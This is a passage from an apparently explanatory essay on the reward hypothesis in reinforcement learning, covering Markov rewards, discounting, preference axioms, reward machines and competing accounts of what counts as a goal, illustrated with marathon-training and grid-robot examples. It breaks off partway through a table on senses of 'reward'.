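Sutton's sentence describes a sum of one number received at each step, but the theorem uses two numbers for each step, and the second is part of the goal. In the meal example, the factor of 0.1 represents the effect of a rich starter on the appetite, so a diner who knew only the rewards could not reliably choose the best meal.

Researchers have always allowed discounting, but they usually choose one factor for the whole task. Bowling and colleagues credit the computer scientist Silviu Pitis with arguing that a single fixed factor cannot capture all the preferences we might consider rational. If he is right, the most common version of reinforcement learning, with a Markov reward and a constant discount factor, is too narrow for the hypothesis to hold, even if all goals are perfectly rational.

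A defender can try to get rid of the second number in two ways. One is to take literally Murphy's reading of discounting as a chance that everything ends. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that one can build this chance into the environment, so that an agent that maximises a plain sum of rewards behaves as if it were discounting. This also works for factors that vary from step to step, as long as none is above 1, since a factor of 2 would need a 200 per cent chance of continuing. However, this changes the environment to suit the reward. A starter that spoils the appetite, for example, would be modelled as a 90 per cent chance that the diner never gets the main course, although the real starter creates no such risk.

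The other way is to multiply the reward by the factors before the agent receives it. Bowling and colleagues choose this method for goals held by a designer. If the first two steps have factors of 0.9, the agent receives a reward of 1 on the third step as 0.81, and it adds up what it receives. This fits Sutton's wording exactly. But the reward the agent receives then depends on all the earlier factors, so it is no longer a Markov reward unless the state includes their running product.

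So for many goals one can keep Sutton's plain sum or the Markov reward, but not both. Sutton's sentence requires only the sum, so the theorem still applies to his claim, read literally. It gives less support to the stronger claim that people often have in mind, that a single number computed from the latest step is all an agent ever needs.

### How far the question is settled

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes the reward hypothesis as "axiomatically settled" and does not contest it on its own terms. But it finds the hypothesis challenged both by the goal that evolution pursues over generations and by the goals that an organism pursues within its lifetime, such as keeping its temperature or acidity steady.

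The critics have also moved closer to the conditional reading. Skalse and Abate argued in 2022 that the hypothesis was false. In their 2024 paper, they speak of limitations and give necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markov reward to exist for each of their three classes of task. The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether a goal that fails the conditions counts against Sutton's hypothesis or falls outside it.

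A critic can also reject the translation, in which case the theorem does not apply. For example, the instruction always to be *able* to return to the start concerns what the agent could have done, but a history contains only what the agent observed and did. The first assumption therefore excludes this goal before any of the five conditions applies.

David Abel, who worked on both the theorem and the earlier counterexamples, now treats the way rewards are connected with preferences as open to revision. Abel and Ho call the rule of comparing policies by what they eventually bring about "just one choice". They expect researchers to find other ways to make the connection, and cite recent work on goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

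People who all accept independence can still apply it to different kinds of chance. Bowling and colleagues apply it to the combined chance from the environment and any coins the agent tosses itself, so a goal that values varied behaviour for its own sake violates it. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies it only to chance from outside the agent. A bonus for randomness in the agent's choices then follows from the axioms instead of violating them.

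A smaller problem is the phrase "if and only if". Bowling and colleagues conclude that, given their assumptions, the hypothesis holds exactly when the five conditions do. The conditions are sufficient for the hypothesis as translated, but not all of them are strictly necessary. The theorem is about rankings of all lotteries, including comparisons between histories of different lengths, whereas under their second assumption policies are compared only after equal numbers of steps. Someone could rank lotteries over histories of equal length by expected return but refuse to compare a history of five steps with one of eight. This person would violate completeness, yet their ranking of every pair of policies could still be matched exactly using a reward.

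The more serious worry is that a defender may use the conditions to dismiss every counterexample. If someone proposes a goal that violates independence, for example, the defender can answer that it is irrational and so not really a goal. If the only evidence of irrationality is that the goal violates a condition, the hypothesis has become true by stipulation. To avoid this, the defender needs a separate reason for thinking the goal is defective.

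Bowling and colleagues offer an argument for independence. Independence implies a weaker principle, sequential consistency, which they think is much harder to reject. Under this principle, if one way of continuing a history is better while that history is only a possibility, it should still be better once the history has happened. Their example of a constrained goal can be adapted to show what goes wrong when the principle is violated. The agent wants as much output as possible, provided that average safety is at least 0.

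| Option | Average output | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1 | −1 |
| Cautious | 0.5 | 0 |
| Safe | 0 | 1 |

If the agent can choose only between the risky and the cautious option, it must take the cautious one, because the risky one breaks the constraint. Suppose instead that a fair coin toss comes first. On heads the agent gets the safe option, and on tails it chooses between the other two. Before the toss, planning to take the risky option on tails gives an average output of 0.5 and an average safety of 0, which is allowed. Planning to take the cautious option gives an average output of only 0.25, so the agent plans to take the risky one. But if the coin lands tails, the risky option has a safety of −1, and taking it now breaks the constraint. An agent that reapplies its goal at each moment will therefore abandon its own plan, even though the plan already accounted for tails.

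This argument doesn't depend on defining goals as whatever satisfies the axioms, but a critic can reply that the agent should carry out the plan it made before the toss, and that its goal was never irrational. If a factory has a limit on its average emissions over the year, for example, a dirty day doesn't break the rule when clean days make up for it, and the manager has no reason to recalculate the average as if the dirty day were the whole year. The theorem doesn't settle this disagreement, because it takes the goal's preferences as given and shows only whether a reward can reproduce them.

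## The view that it is a working assumption to be judged by its use

Bowling and colleagues took "can be well thought of as" to mean that two rankings agree exactly. In ordinary English, people use the phrase to recommend a way of thinking, and Sutton seems to have meant it that way. The reward hypothesis comes first in Sutton's *Fourteen Declarative Principles of Experience-Oriented Intelligence*, a list of claims about how minds work. In the seventh principle, Sutton uses the same phrase about knowledge, which "can be well thought of as" predictions of experience. In a note under the list, Sutton explains that "is" in these principles can mean "insight can be gained by thinking of it as". Sutton adds that the principles are absolutist on purpose, and that some would still be interesting without the word "all".

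Without "all" in the hypothesis, a counterexample like the cup and the saucer need not refute it. Its usefulness as a working assumption then depends on how often such cases come up and how much trouble they cause.

### A useful assumption and a dogma

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues compare the reward hypothesis to the expected utility hypothesis in economics, which says that people choose between gambles as if maximising the average of some utility function. Suppose a household pays $300 a year to insure against a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $200,000. Without insurance it would lose only $200 a year on average. An economist who adopts the hypothesis looks for a utility function that would make the purchase worthwhile, rather than dismissing it as a mistake, and uses that function to predict how the household will treat other risks. Economists kept working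 this way after 1953, when Maurice Allais described a pattern of choices that no utility function can reproduce.

The reward hypothesis divides the work of reinforcement learning into choosing a reward and building an algorithm that looks for a policy to maximise it. People who improve the algorithm don't need to know whether the reward represents winning at backgammon or the output of a vat of bacteria. Abel and colleagues credit the hypothesis with starting a research programme that produced many of the field's best-known results, and they write that it is "not deserving of the title" of dogma.

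Abel and colleagues include the reward hypothesis among the three anyway, because researchers often take it for granted. They liken it to the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that an idealised computer can carry out any calculation a person could do by following fixed rules. Computer scientists often build on that thesis but seldom argue for it. The danger is that assuming the reward hypothesis restricts goals without anyone noticing. According to Abel and colleagues, a designer who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to meet the five conditions of the Markov Reward Theorem, whether or not they suit it.

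They therefore want the field to abandon the other two dogmas, focusing on environments at the expense of agents and treating learning as a search that stops once it finds a solution. They would keep reward, but they want designers to know what they give up by using it and to be open to other ways of stating goals. The title is a tribute to the philosopher W. V. Quine's essay "Two Dogmas of Empiricism", and they admit that "dogma" sounds harsher than they intend.

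### A goal for one observer and not for another

Whether a description is useful depends on who is using it. In the short essay *The Definition of Intelligence* (2016), Sutton asks how we can tell whether a system really has a goal or only seems to, and answers that a system has a goal only in relation to an observer. It has a goal, for that observer, if thinking about it in terms of outcomes is more useful for predicting or controlling it than thinking in terms of mechanisms. Sutton is following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called this way of looking at a system a "stance".

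A homeowner who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees expects the room to return to 20 after someone closes a window, and doesn't need to know how the switch works. A repairer called to a room stuck at 14 degrees gets no help from the idea that the thermostat is aiming at 20, and has to find the broken part. On Sutton's account, the thermostat has a goal relative to the homeowner but not relative to the repairer.

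Sutton's other example is a chess program. A weak player does best to assume that the program is trying to checkmate them and will therefore reply well. Its programmer may know that it looks only four moves ahead, and can set a trap that works on the fifth. Sutton adds the condition that the program doesn't look very far ahead. If it did, even its programmer couldn't follow the calculation and would also have to predict its moves from its aim.

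In a 2001 note, Sutton used an example from the psychologist William James that helps explain when outcomes are the better guide. A bubble rising through water gets trapped if an upturned jar is in its way. A frog swimming up for air may also get trapped, but it keeps trying other directions until it gets past the jar. We can therefore predict fairly safely that the frog will reach the surface wherever the jar is, but we need to know the jar's position to predict what the bubble will do.

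This account changes what would make the reward hypothesis false. If there is no further fact about what the thermostat is really after, a critic can't show that a proposed reward differs from the thermostat's true goal. The critic can only argue that, for certain people and tasks, thinking in terms of reward is less useful than some alternative. Whether it is less useful is still a factual question, because one description can predict better than another.

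Sutton's essay doesn't show that *reward* is the useful description. Saying that a thermostat "keeps the room at 20 degrees" already describes an outcome, and it lets the homeowner make every prediction they need. Suppose we replace that description with an hourly reward of minus the number of degrees from 20. This adds the claim that one hour at two degrees out is exactly as bad as two hours at one degree out. If we square the difference, the single hour becomes twice as bad as the two hours. The thermostat's behaviour supports neither claim, since it switches the heating on and off in the same way under both. So if the reward is useful here, it must be for some reason other than predicting what the thermostat does.

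### What a Markov reward makes possible

The reason is mainly that it makes good plans much easier to calculate. Take an open grid of 10 by 10 cells with an exit in one corner and a reward of −1 per step. The opposite corner is 18 steps from the exit, and there are about 69 billion different sequences of 18 moves. A computer doesn't need to try them all, because it can work out the value of each cell, meaning the best expected return from that cell onwards. When the result of each move is certain, the values satisfy

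v(s) = the largest, over the available actions a, of r(s, a) + γv(s′)

where s′ is the cell that the action leads to. If chance affects the result, the computer averages over the possible next cells. This is a version of the Bellman equation, which the mathematician Richard Bellman introduced.

With no discounting, a cell next to the exit has a value of −1, a cell two steps away has a value of −2, and so on. The computer can find these values by dynamic programming, which starts with a value of 0 in every cell and repeatedly applies the formula to all of them. After 18 rounds, all the values are right. Each round compares four moves in each of 100 cells, so this takes about 7,200 small calculations.

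Once the robot has the values, it only needs to look one step ahead and move to the neighbouring cell with the highest value. As Sutton and Barto explain in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, this choice is also best in the long run, because the values already account for everything that can follow.

The same relation allows a robot to learn without a map. Suppose it estimates the value of its present cell at −9, takes a step with a reward of −1, and arrives in a cell whose value it estimates at −5. This suggests that the first cell's value is about −6, so the robot moves its estimate from −9 towards −6. It can learn this way from every step, without waiting for the run to end. Sutton claims in his list of principles that all efficient methods for solving problems of this kind estimate values along the way.

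These methods need a Markov reward. If a robot is rewarded at the exit only when it has already rung a bell, the formula has no single value for the cell beside the exit.

Even with a Markov reward, solving a problem exactly is often impractical. Sutton and Barto note that backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, so solving its Bellman equation would take thousands of years. Programs approximate the solution instead. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro, played exceptionally well, although it may have made very bad decisions in positions that never come up against experts.

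Sutton and Barto also defend the hypothesis by its record, writing that in practice it "has proved to be flexible and widely applicable". To make a robot walk, researchers have rewarded it in proportion to its forward motion. A robot that collects empty cans might get +1 for each can and a negative reward when it bumps into something or when somebody yells at it. These examples are good evidence that reward is useful for many tasks, but weaker evidence that it is useful for all of them, because a list of successes leaves out the tasks that nobody has managed, or tried, to state as a reward.

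### What it costs to remember

The usual way to handle a goal that depends on the past is to add the relevant facts about the past to the state. The Bellman equation then applies again, but over a larger set of states.

Suppose the robot must visit cell A, then B, then C, on the same grid of 100 cells. The robot's current cell does not determine where it should go next, because its next target could be any of the three. A reward machine, which Toro Icarte and colleagues describe in *Reward Machines* (2020), keeps track of which target is next. The machine starts in stage 0, moves to stage 1 when the robot reaches A and to stage 2 when the robot then reaches B, and gives a reward of +1 when the robot then reaches C. If the robot goes to C first, the machine stays in stage 0.

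The learning algorithm treats each combination of cell and stage as a state, as in *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024). With 100 cells and four stages, counting the finished one, there are 400 states, though slightly fewer matter because the task ends at C. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the machine adds just enough memory to make the history-dependent reward Markov again, so that standard algorithms work.

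Four times as many states is a modest price. But every independent yes-or-no fact that the robot has to remember doubles the number:

| Task on a grid of 100 cells | Memory needed | States |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the exit | None | 100 |
| Visit A, then B, then C | 4 stages | 400 |
| Visit A, B and C in any order | 2³ = 8 combinations | 800 |
| Visit 20 places in a fixed order | 21 stages | 2,100 |
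| Visit 20 places in any order | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations | About 105 million |

At 1,000 steps per second, a simulated robot that never repeated a state would take less than half a second to go through 400 states, 29 hours to go through 105 million, and about 3,500 years if it had 40 places to visit in any order. A short instruction such as "visit them all" can therefore take far more time than a long list of instructions in a fixed order.

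Some goals need unlimited memory. If the reward depends on how many times the robot has ever visited a cell, no finite number of stages is enough. Toro Icarte and colleagues give this kind of counting as an example of something a reward machine can't express.

These figures assume that the robot learns about each state separately, but it doesn't have to. A step from one cell to the next has the same physical result at every stage, so an algorithm that has the machine's rules can use one step to improve its estimates for all the stages. *Numeric Reward Machines* includes algorithms that use the machine's structure to learn from less experience. A program can also estimate values with a formula that has far fewer adjustable numbers than there are states, as backgammon programs must.

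The programmer or the agent still has to decide what is worth remembering. Sutton (2001), in *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence*, warned that systems which rely too much on manual tuning can't grow beyond what a few programmers can hold in their heads. Sutton's principles therefore require the agent to learn how to represent the state. This can be hard when the reward arrives late. In the task of visiting A, B and C, the robot gets no reward when it reaches A, so it has no immediate sign that the visit matters. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) separates tasks by whether the reward guides the steps at which the memory has to change.

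### How a recommendation can fail

Nobody can refute a recommendation with a counterexample. A supporter can respond to the risk-averse and modal goals that Skalse and Abate put forward by saying that we should think in terms of reward wherever it helps. But the habit of thinking in terms of reward can hide the fact that it suits a particular goal badly. Suppose a designer wants a robot always to be able to return to its starting point, and gives it a penalty of 10 for going through the one door that is known to lock. If the robot then gets shut in behind a different door, the designer will probably add another penalty, and may never notice that a list of penalties for particular doors is a poor way to state the goal.

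A discussion after a talk by Abel in March 2026 shows how easily one can explain away a bad fit. Hadi (2026), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*, reports that the neuroscientist Michael DeWeese defended reward on practical grounds, because brains seem to use a common currency for things as different as eating an apple and walking on a beach. DeWeese suggested that apparent violations of the five conditions might come from the shortcuts that limited brains take. That explanation needs separate evidence of the shortcuts. Abel and DeWeese agreed that it is worth knowing what the reward view commits us to, whether or not we adopt it.

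The best reply to the objection is that people do give up working assumptions, usually because something else works better. Sutton describes how, in computer chess, many early programs contained rules about which kinds of move to make in different kinds of position. As programmers added rules, the rules interacted in unexpected ways, and the programs became unreliable and lost out to programs that searched through possible moves. This happened without anyone proving that the rule-based approach was impossible. Designers could give up the reward hypothesis in the same way if they got better results by stating goals in another form.

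Abel and Ho list some of the candidates, which they call goal languages. They compare what each language can express and what kinds of computation it allows:

| Goal language | What it asks for | Dynamic programming | Expresses more than Markov reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | The highest expected return | Yes | – |
| Average reward | The highest reward per step in the long run | Yes | Yes |
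| Constrained | A high return within limits on other quantities | Yes | Yes |
| Lexicographic | Strict priorities among several aims | No | Yes |
| Satisficing | A result that is good enough | Unknown | Yes |
| Distributional | The highest expected return, while tracking its whole spread | Yes | No |
| Temporal logic | Events in a certain order, or never | Yes | Yes |

Judged by these two columns alone, Markov reward comes out worse than average reward, constraints and temporal logic, which all express more and still allow dynamic programming. But two languages marked "yes" can require very different amounts of work. Abel and Ho point out that average reward is known to be harder to compute than discounted reward. A fair comparison would have to measure how much computation and experience each language needs on the same tasks, as well as which goals it can express.

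Abel and Ho also suggest comparing how well goals in each language generalise and how easily they combine. A language with operations for "and", "or" and "not" lets a runner build "run the marathon and don't get injured" from two existing goals. Two statements of nearly the same goal can also differ in usefulness. In their example, "cook at home more" is probably a better starting point for planning than "eat out less", because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid.

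Markov reward would start this comparison with a large advantage, because researchers have spent decades writing algorithms for it. Abel and Ho think that the field arguably chose its standard assumptions partly to make values easy to compute. A new language might therefore do badly at first only because few people have worked on it. Hamidi and Deacon, in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, describe open-ended search, a rival that would be especially hard to score. It looks for variants that are new and merely viable instead of converging on the best one. A variant that performs badly now may lead to a breakthrough later, so a comparison that stopped too early would miss the main advantage of open-ended search.

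People could also stop using reward to state goals but keep using it to train agents. A designer can write "A, then B, then C" as a short formula in temporal logic, and a program can translate the formula into a reward machine. The robot then learns by maximising reward over the same 400 states as before, but the designer never had to think about reward. Whether this counts against the hypothesis depends on whether we take the hypothesis as advice for people who state goals or for people who write learning algorithms.

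## What should count as a goal

Reinforcement learning uses the word "goal" in two ways, and both appear in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook. In their statement of the reward hypothesis, an agent's goal is to maximise its return. In their example of a man making breakfast, his goals are to grasp a spoon and get to the refrigerator. He can finish getting to the refrigerator, but he can never finish maximising his return. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) also describes the field's use of the word as conflicted.

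Much of the disagreement about the reward hypothesis comes from the word "goal". The hypothesis looks trivial if a goal is a single policy, false if a goal can be any set of policies, and true under certain conditions if a goal is a ranking of outcomes. Other researchers think of a goal as a condition to be reached, a mental representation that guides action, or a program that scores behaviour.

A goal adapted from Abel and Ho makes these five answers easier to compare: run the marathon in under four hours without getting injured. Suppose that a runner can choose between three plans with these chances:

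| Plan | Under four hours, uninjured | Uninjured, but slower or not running | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard training | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Gradual training | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Staying at home | 0% | 100% | 0% |

### A way of behaving

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes Sutton's sentence to define a goal as the behaviour that results from maximising return, but adopts Bowling and colleagues' definition instead. If a goal is a behaviour, the runner's goal might be to follow the gradual plan, session by session. A reward of 0 for each prescribed session and −1 for anything else makes that plan optimal, which meets the weaker standard for expressing a goal.

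Like any reward that copies a policy, this one leaves out the reason for the plan and the ranking of the alternatives. It still rewards the long run in week six even if the runner has a cold, and it scores skipping a stretch as low as running on a broken ankle.

Abel and colleagues allow the designer to accept several policies. Suppose the runner needs exactly one long run each weekend, on either day. If the state is only the day of the week, no Markov reward can make these two plans better than all the others, for the same reason as with the cup and the saucer. They add that such tasks remain inexpressible even if one judges policies by their value in every state instead of only at the start.

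A stranger counterexample involves a state that the agent never visits. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, by Abel, Dabney and colleagues, describes an environment with a left state and a right state. The agent starts on the left and never reaches the right. The only acceptable policy takes action 2 on the left and action 1 on the right, so a policy that takes action 2 in both states is unacceptable. The two policies produce the same histories, so every reward gives them the same return, even if the reward depends on history. Abel and colleagues count this as a task that reward cannot express, though they find the either-or kind of task more interesting.

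Bowling and colleagues reply that it isn't a goal. On their account, the agent can prefer one policy to another only because it prefers what happens under the first, and here the same things happen under both. They also use the example to support their objection that if a goal is defined as a policy, the agent needs no intelligence to work out what to do.

The dispute matters more for two runners who follow the same plan and run the same race, but differ in what they would do if a park gate were open. One would take a shortcut through the park, but the gate is always locked. Someone might still prefer the honest runner. If the gate has a chance p of being open, a penalty of 10 for the shortcut makes the honest runner's expected return higher by 10p, which is 0.01 if the chance is 1 in 1,000 and zero if the gate is certain to be locked. A designer with any doubt about the gate can therefore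 express the preference as a reward. If the designer has no doubt, the preference is about the runner's character, and Bowling and colleagues' definition excludes it. That exclusion matters little if the designer only wants something done, but it matters more if being honest, and not just acting honestly, can be a purpose.

Their objection that the behavioural view leaves no role for intelligence is strongest when the goal lists every action. It is weaker when the designer uses a test to pick out a set of policies, such as "any plan with at least a 40 per cent chance of success", because the runner still has to find a plan that passes.

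### A ranking of outcomes

For Bowling and colleagues, as for Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, a goal is a ranking of what might happen, including gambles. In the marathon example, success is best and injury is worst. Give them utilities of 1 and 0, and write m for the utility of staying uninjured without succeeding. The three plans are then worth:

Hard training = 0.5 + 0.1m

Gradual training = 0.45 + 0.45m

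Staying at home = m

Hard training is best if m is below about 0.14, gradual training if m is between about 0.14 and 0.82, and staying at home if m is above about 0.82. The words "run the marathon in under four hours without getting injured" don't determine m, so a runner who has said only this has not yet given a ranking.

If the runner settles on 0.5, the designer can give a reward of 1, 0.5 or 0 at the end, as long as the state records the time and any injury. The plans then have expected returns of 0.55, 0.675 and 0.5. This meets the stronger standard, because ranking every plan by expected return gives the runner's own ranking.

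But by "without getting injured" the runner may mean, for example, that avoiding injury has strict priority, so staying at home beats any plan with the slightest risk of injury. No value of m can represent this goal, which violates continuity. If m is 1, success is no better than staying at home, but the runner does want to succeed. If m is below 1, a small enough risk of injury is worth taking.

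A goal might also limit risk, for example by allowing at most a 15 per cent chance of injury. Hard training exceeds the limit, so gradual training is best. But if the runner has only a 1-in-4 chance of getting a place in the race and otherwise stays at home, the overall chance of injury from hard training is 10 per cent. Hard training is then within the limit, and it becomes the better plan because it is more likely to succeed. This violates independence in the same way as the earlier choice between the risky and the cautious option. Bowling and colleagues show that such constrained goals can also violate continuity.

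### A condition to be reached

According to Abel and Ho, a goal in classical planning, an older branch of artificial intelligence, is usually a condition that a situation either meets or doesn't. For a runner, the condition might be finishing in under four hours without injury. If the reward is 1 for meeting the condition and 0 otherwise, the expected return equals the probability of success.

By this measure hard training is best, scoring 0.5 against 0.45 for gradual training, even though it injures the runner four times as often. The condition treats all failures alike, which amounts to setting m to 0 in the ranking, so finishing healthy in 4:01 counts as no better than ending up in hospital. The reward reproduces the condition's division of outcomes into successes and failures. But the condition applies only to situations, not to the chances of reaching them, so the rule that a higher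 probability of success is better comes from the reward.

A condition on the final situation also fails to capture "without getting injured". A runner who tears a muscle in training and recovers by race day would still meet the condition at the finish line. The designer can fix this by recording past injuries in the state or by using temporal logic. Abel and Ho list ordinary first-order logic, unlike temporal logic, as only as expressive as Markov reward.

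Researchers often combine this use of "goal" with the one about maximising return. According to *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025), reinforcement learning models often treat states with a high reward as end goals and states with a high value as subgoals. For example, reaching the start line of a race brings no reward, but a runner who gets there fit and uninjured has a good chance of earning one later. Getting to the refrigerator is likewise a subgoal for a man who wants breakfast.

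### Goals that can be finished

A goal can be completed if it is a condition to be met. *Goals as reward-producing programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) mentions Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space of a particular grocery store's car park and finished when he had parked in the last one. If his goal had been to park as many times as possible, no number of spaces would have completed it.

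If a goal can be completed, a designer can express it as a reward of 1 on completion and 0 at every later step. The return then stays at 1 whatever the agent does next. Bowling and colleagues' definition covers both this kind of goal and ongoing ones, because it compares policies from some step onwards and doesn't require rewards to continue.

This translation loses the idea of having done enough. Suppose the runner already has a 95 per cent chance of success and could raise it to 96 per cent by missing every friend's wedding this year. A reward that depends only on the marathon favours missing the weddings. Most people with this goal would think 95 per cent was enough. The designer can add a penalty for each missed wedding, but then has to decide how many percentage points of success a wedding is worth. Satisficing avoids this calculation, because any result that is good enough will do.

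Curiosity is another aim that ends when it is satisfied. Ady and colleagues describe a reader who can't put a novel down, finishes it, and goes back to the bookshop for a different one. They built a simulated agent that behaves similarly on a grid. When a certain place makes the agent curious, the program picks a target and computes temporary values from a reward of −1 for every step until the agent arrives. The program then deletes the target and resets the temporary values to zero. A separate set of lasting values lets the agent learn to return to the place that made it curious, as the reader returns to the shop.

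While the agent is curious, it maximises a reward, but the rules for when its curiosity starts and stops are in the program around the reward. The usual remedy is to move these rules into the reward by adding to the state whether the agent is curious and about what. This makes the two uses of "goal" compatible but requires a larger state.

### A representation that guides action

Psychologists tend to place goals in the mind. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, takes from psychology the idea that a goal is a cognitive representation to which an organism commits itself. This definition excludes the thermostat, which can have a goal on Sutton's observer-based account. For a learning machine, the survey defines a goal as a compact description of the goal paired with a reward function that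 measures progress towards it, so reward is only part of the goal.

Abel and Ho emphasise two properties of goals but do not offer them as a strict definition. First, goals control rational behaviour, unlike desires, which may have no effect on what a person does, and habits, which may not be rational. Second, goals combine with other goals and with knowledge. A runner who wants to run a marathon and avoid injury still goes for practice runs, but lengthens them gradually. If the runner learns that stretching prevents injuries, they will add stretching to their routine.

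Experimenters use this flexibility to tell goals from habits. They can train a rat to find water in a maze and then move the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence that it was pursuing a goal. If it keeps going there, it was probably acting from habit.

Combining two goals differs from combining the behaviours that serve them. In Abel and Ho's example, a rat has a big piece of cheese ahead of it, a small blue piece off to one side and a small pink piece off to the other. Its best path bends towards the blue piece if it wants the big and blue pieces, and towards the pink if it wants the big and pink ones. The average of the two paths may go straight to the big piece and miss both small ones. A rat that combines the goals before working out a path collects all three. The runner would make the same mistake by averaging 80 kilometres a week, for speed,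 with none, for safety. Forty kilometres a week could easily be too little for a fast time and, without a gradual build-up, still enough to cause an injury.

Rewards are easier to combine than paths, but the designer needs the right rule for combining them, and the numbers alone don't determine which rule that is. Suppose that one reward gives 1 for finishing a race in under four hours and another gives 1 for avoiding injury. If the designer adds them, a runner who stays at home gets 1, and so does one who finishes fast with a torn muscle. The sum lets success at one goal make up for failure at the other. To require both, the designer can take the smaller of the two numbers at the end, which is 1 only if the runner achieves both goals.

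Commitment is harder to express as a reward. Two people may rank all outcomes the same way, though one is training for a marathon and the other only wishes to have run one. The same reward represents both rankings, so to tell the two people apart, we have to look at whether each acts on their ranking.

### A program that keeps score

Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that distilling all goals directly into reward functions is insufficient, both for people who specify goals to machines and for agents that set their own tasks. Davidson and colleagues instead treat a goal as a program that scores a record of behaviour. A program for the marathon could return 0 if the record included an injury, and otherwise 1 or 0.5 depending on the finishing time.

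Davidson and colleagues wanted to see whether programs could capture goals that people invent. They put participants in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and asked each to make up a one-player game with a scoring system. They contacted 192 people, of whom 114 finished, and kept 98 games after removing duplicates, unclear descriptions and games that broke the rules. They then translated the games by hand into a formal language based on one from classical planning. Each program has a part that describes how to play and a part that scores what happened.

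The games shared many components. Of 126 different structures in the programs, the five most common made up almost half of all occurrences, while 63 appeared only once. People also used common sense about objects. Their games involved throwing balls and stacking blocks, and a few involved throwing blocks, but none involved stacking balls.

Davidson and colleagues also built a model that invents games. It learned to tell the 98 human games from about 100,000 damaged copies, then searched for new programs that resembled the human ones. A second group of 100 people rated human and machine-made games on seven qualities, such as how fun and how human-like they were. The ratings showed no significant difference between the human games and machine-made games of the same general types. Machine-made games of types that no participant had invented scored worse, including on how human-like they were.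 The raters didn't agree very well, so the study could have missed small differences between the human games and the machine-made games of the same types.

A score is not enough to make a goal, as one of the odder machine-generated games shows. The player throws golf balls at a bin and stacks blocks, but loses four points for every golf ball that lands in the bin. Although the program runs and produces a score, it is hard to say what the player is supposed to achieve.

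The experiment supports the reward hypothesis for a certain class of goals, since nearly a hundred playful goals turned out to have a workable scoring program. It can't show that all goals have one, because the instructions required a scoring system and the researchers dropped games they couldn't interpret. They note that one can always score a goal by rewarding its achievement, but this assumes that somebody can tell when the goal has been achieved. They give "I want to do well in school" as a difficult case, and suggest that it might need a range of programs, each with some probability.

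An agent that receives only the score also loses the structure that makes programs attractive. In their follow-up paper, *Goal inference using reward-producing programs in a novel physics environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) point out that when a child explains the rules of a new game, we can play it at once and suggest variations. A runner with the marathon program can change "four hours" to "three and a half", but a runner who receives only a score of 0.5 can't, because they don't know there was a time limit.

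### Form and meaning

Reward can express the marathon goal on all five accounts, but not to the same standard, and something different goes missing each time:

| What a goal is | Reward for the marathon | Standard met | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way of behaving | 0 for each prescribed session, −1 otherwise | Weaker | The reason for the plan and the order of the alternatives |
| A ranking of outcomes | 1 for success, m if merely uninjured, 0 if injured | Stronger | Strict priorities and limits on risk |
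| A condition to be reached | 1 if the condition holds, otherwise 0 | Stronger, if plans rank by their chance of success | Differences between failures, and the idea of "enough" |
| A mental representation | The same as for the ranking it contains | Stronger, for the ranking only | Commitment, and the way the goal combines with others |
| A scoring program | The program's score | Stronger, if plans rank by their average score | The parts of the program |

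In a September 2026 paper, Abel and Ho offer an explanation of why people give such different answers. They borrow the distinction between syntax and semantics from linguistics. "Rex chased the neighbor's cat" and "The neighbor's cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but have the same meaning. They propose that in reinforcement learning, rewards are the form of a goal and preferences are its meaning. On this view, a ranking of outcomes describes what a goal means, while a logical condition and a scoring program are ways of writing one down, so someone could accept all three answers.

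Abel and Ho's treatment of intermediate goals shows what it takes to change the form of a goal without changing its meaning. Suppose the runner's practice results predict a marathon time of 4:30, and a coach offers 1 point for every minute of improvement over the previous day. Steady progress to 3:55 earns 35 points. But a runner who alternates between 4:30 and 4:20 earns 10 points every second day without ever getting under four hours. If the coach also takes away a point for every minute lost, alternating earns nothing overall. Abel and Ho cite a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues that added rewards may change which behaviour is best unless they have a form like this, in which gains and losses cancel.

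In this example, Abel and Ho count the meaning as preserved if the best behaviour stays the same. Elsewhere they use a stronger standard, by which two utility functions mean the same if they give the same preference ordering. In the marathon example, the runner's best plan is gradual training whether m is 0.5 or 0.8, so these are the same goal by the weaker standard. They are different goals by the stronger standard, because the second-best plan is hard training when m is 0.5 and staying at home when m is 0.8.

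If a goal means a set of preferences, the reward hypothesis is a claim about which preferences reward can express, and a counterexample is a preference it cannot express. Abel and Ho speculate that any account of goals that relates to experience can be put as a preference relation of some kind. That would suit the hypothesis, but the form of a goal would still matter. A runner training for a marathon and someone who only wishes to have run one may have identical preferences, yet most people would say that only the runner in training has the goal.

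## What reward is and whose goal it expresses

The goal of running a marathon belongs to the runner. When somebody trains a robot by reward, it is less clear whose goal the reward expresses. The designer wants something done, and the robot receives numbers as reward. The robot might come to aim at what the designer wants, at the numbers, or at something else. People often misunderstand one another about this because they use "reward" for several different things.

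### Four things called reward

Suppose a designer gives a cleaning robot 1 for each unit of dirt it collects. "Reward" can then mean any of these:

| Sense of "reward" | In the cleaning robot | Whether the hypothesis needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The number received | A 1 that reaches the learning program | Yes |
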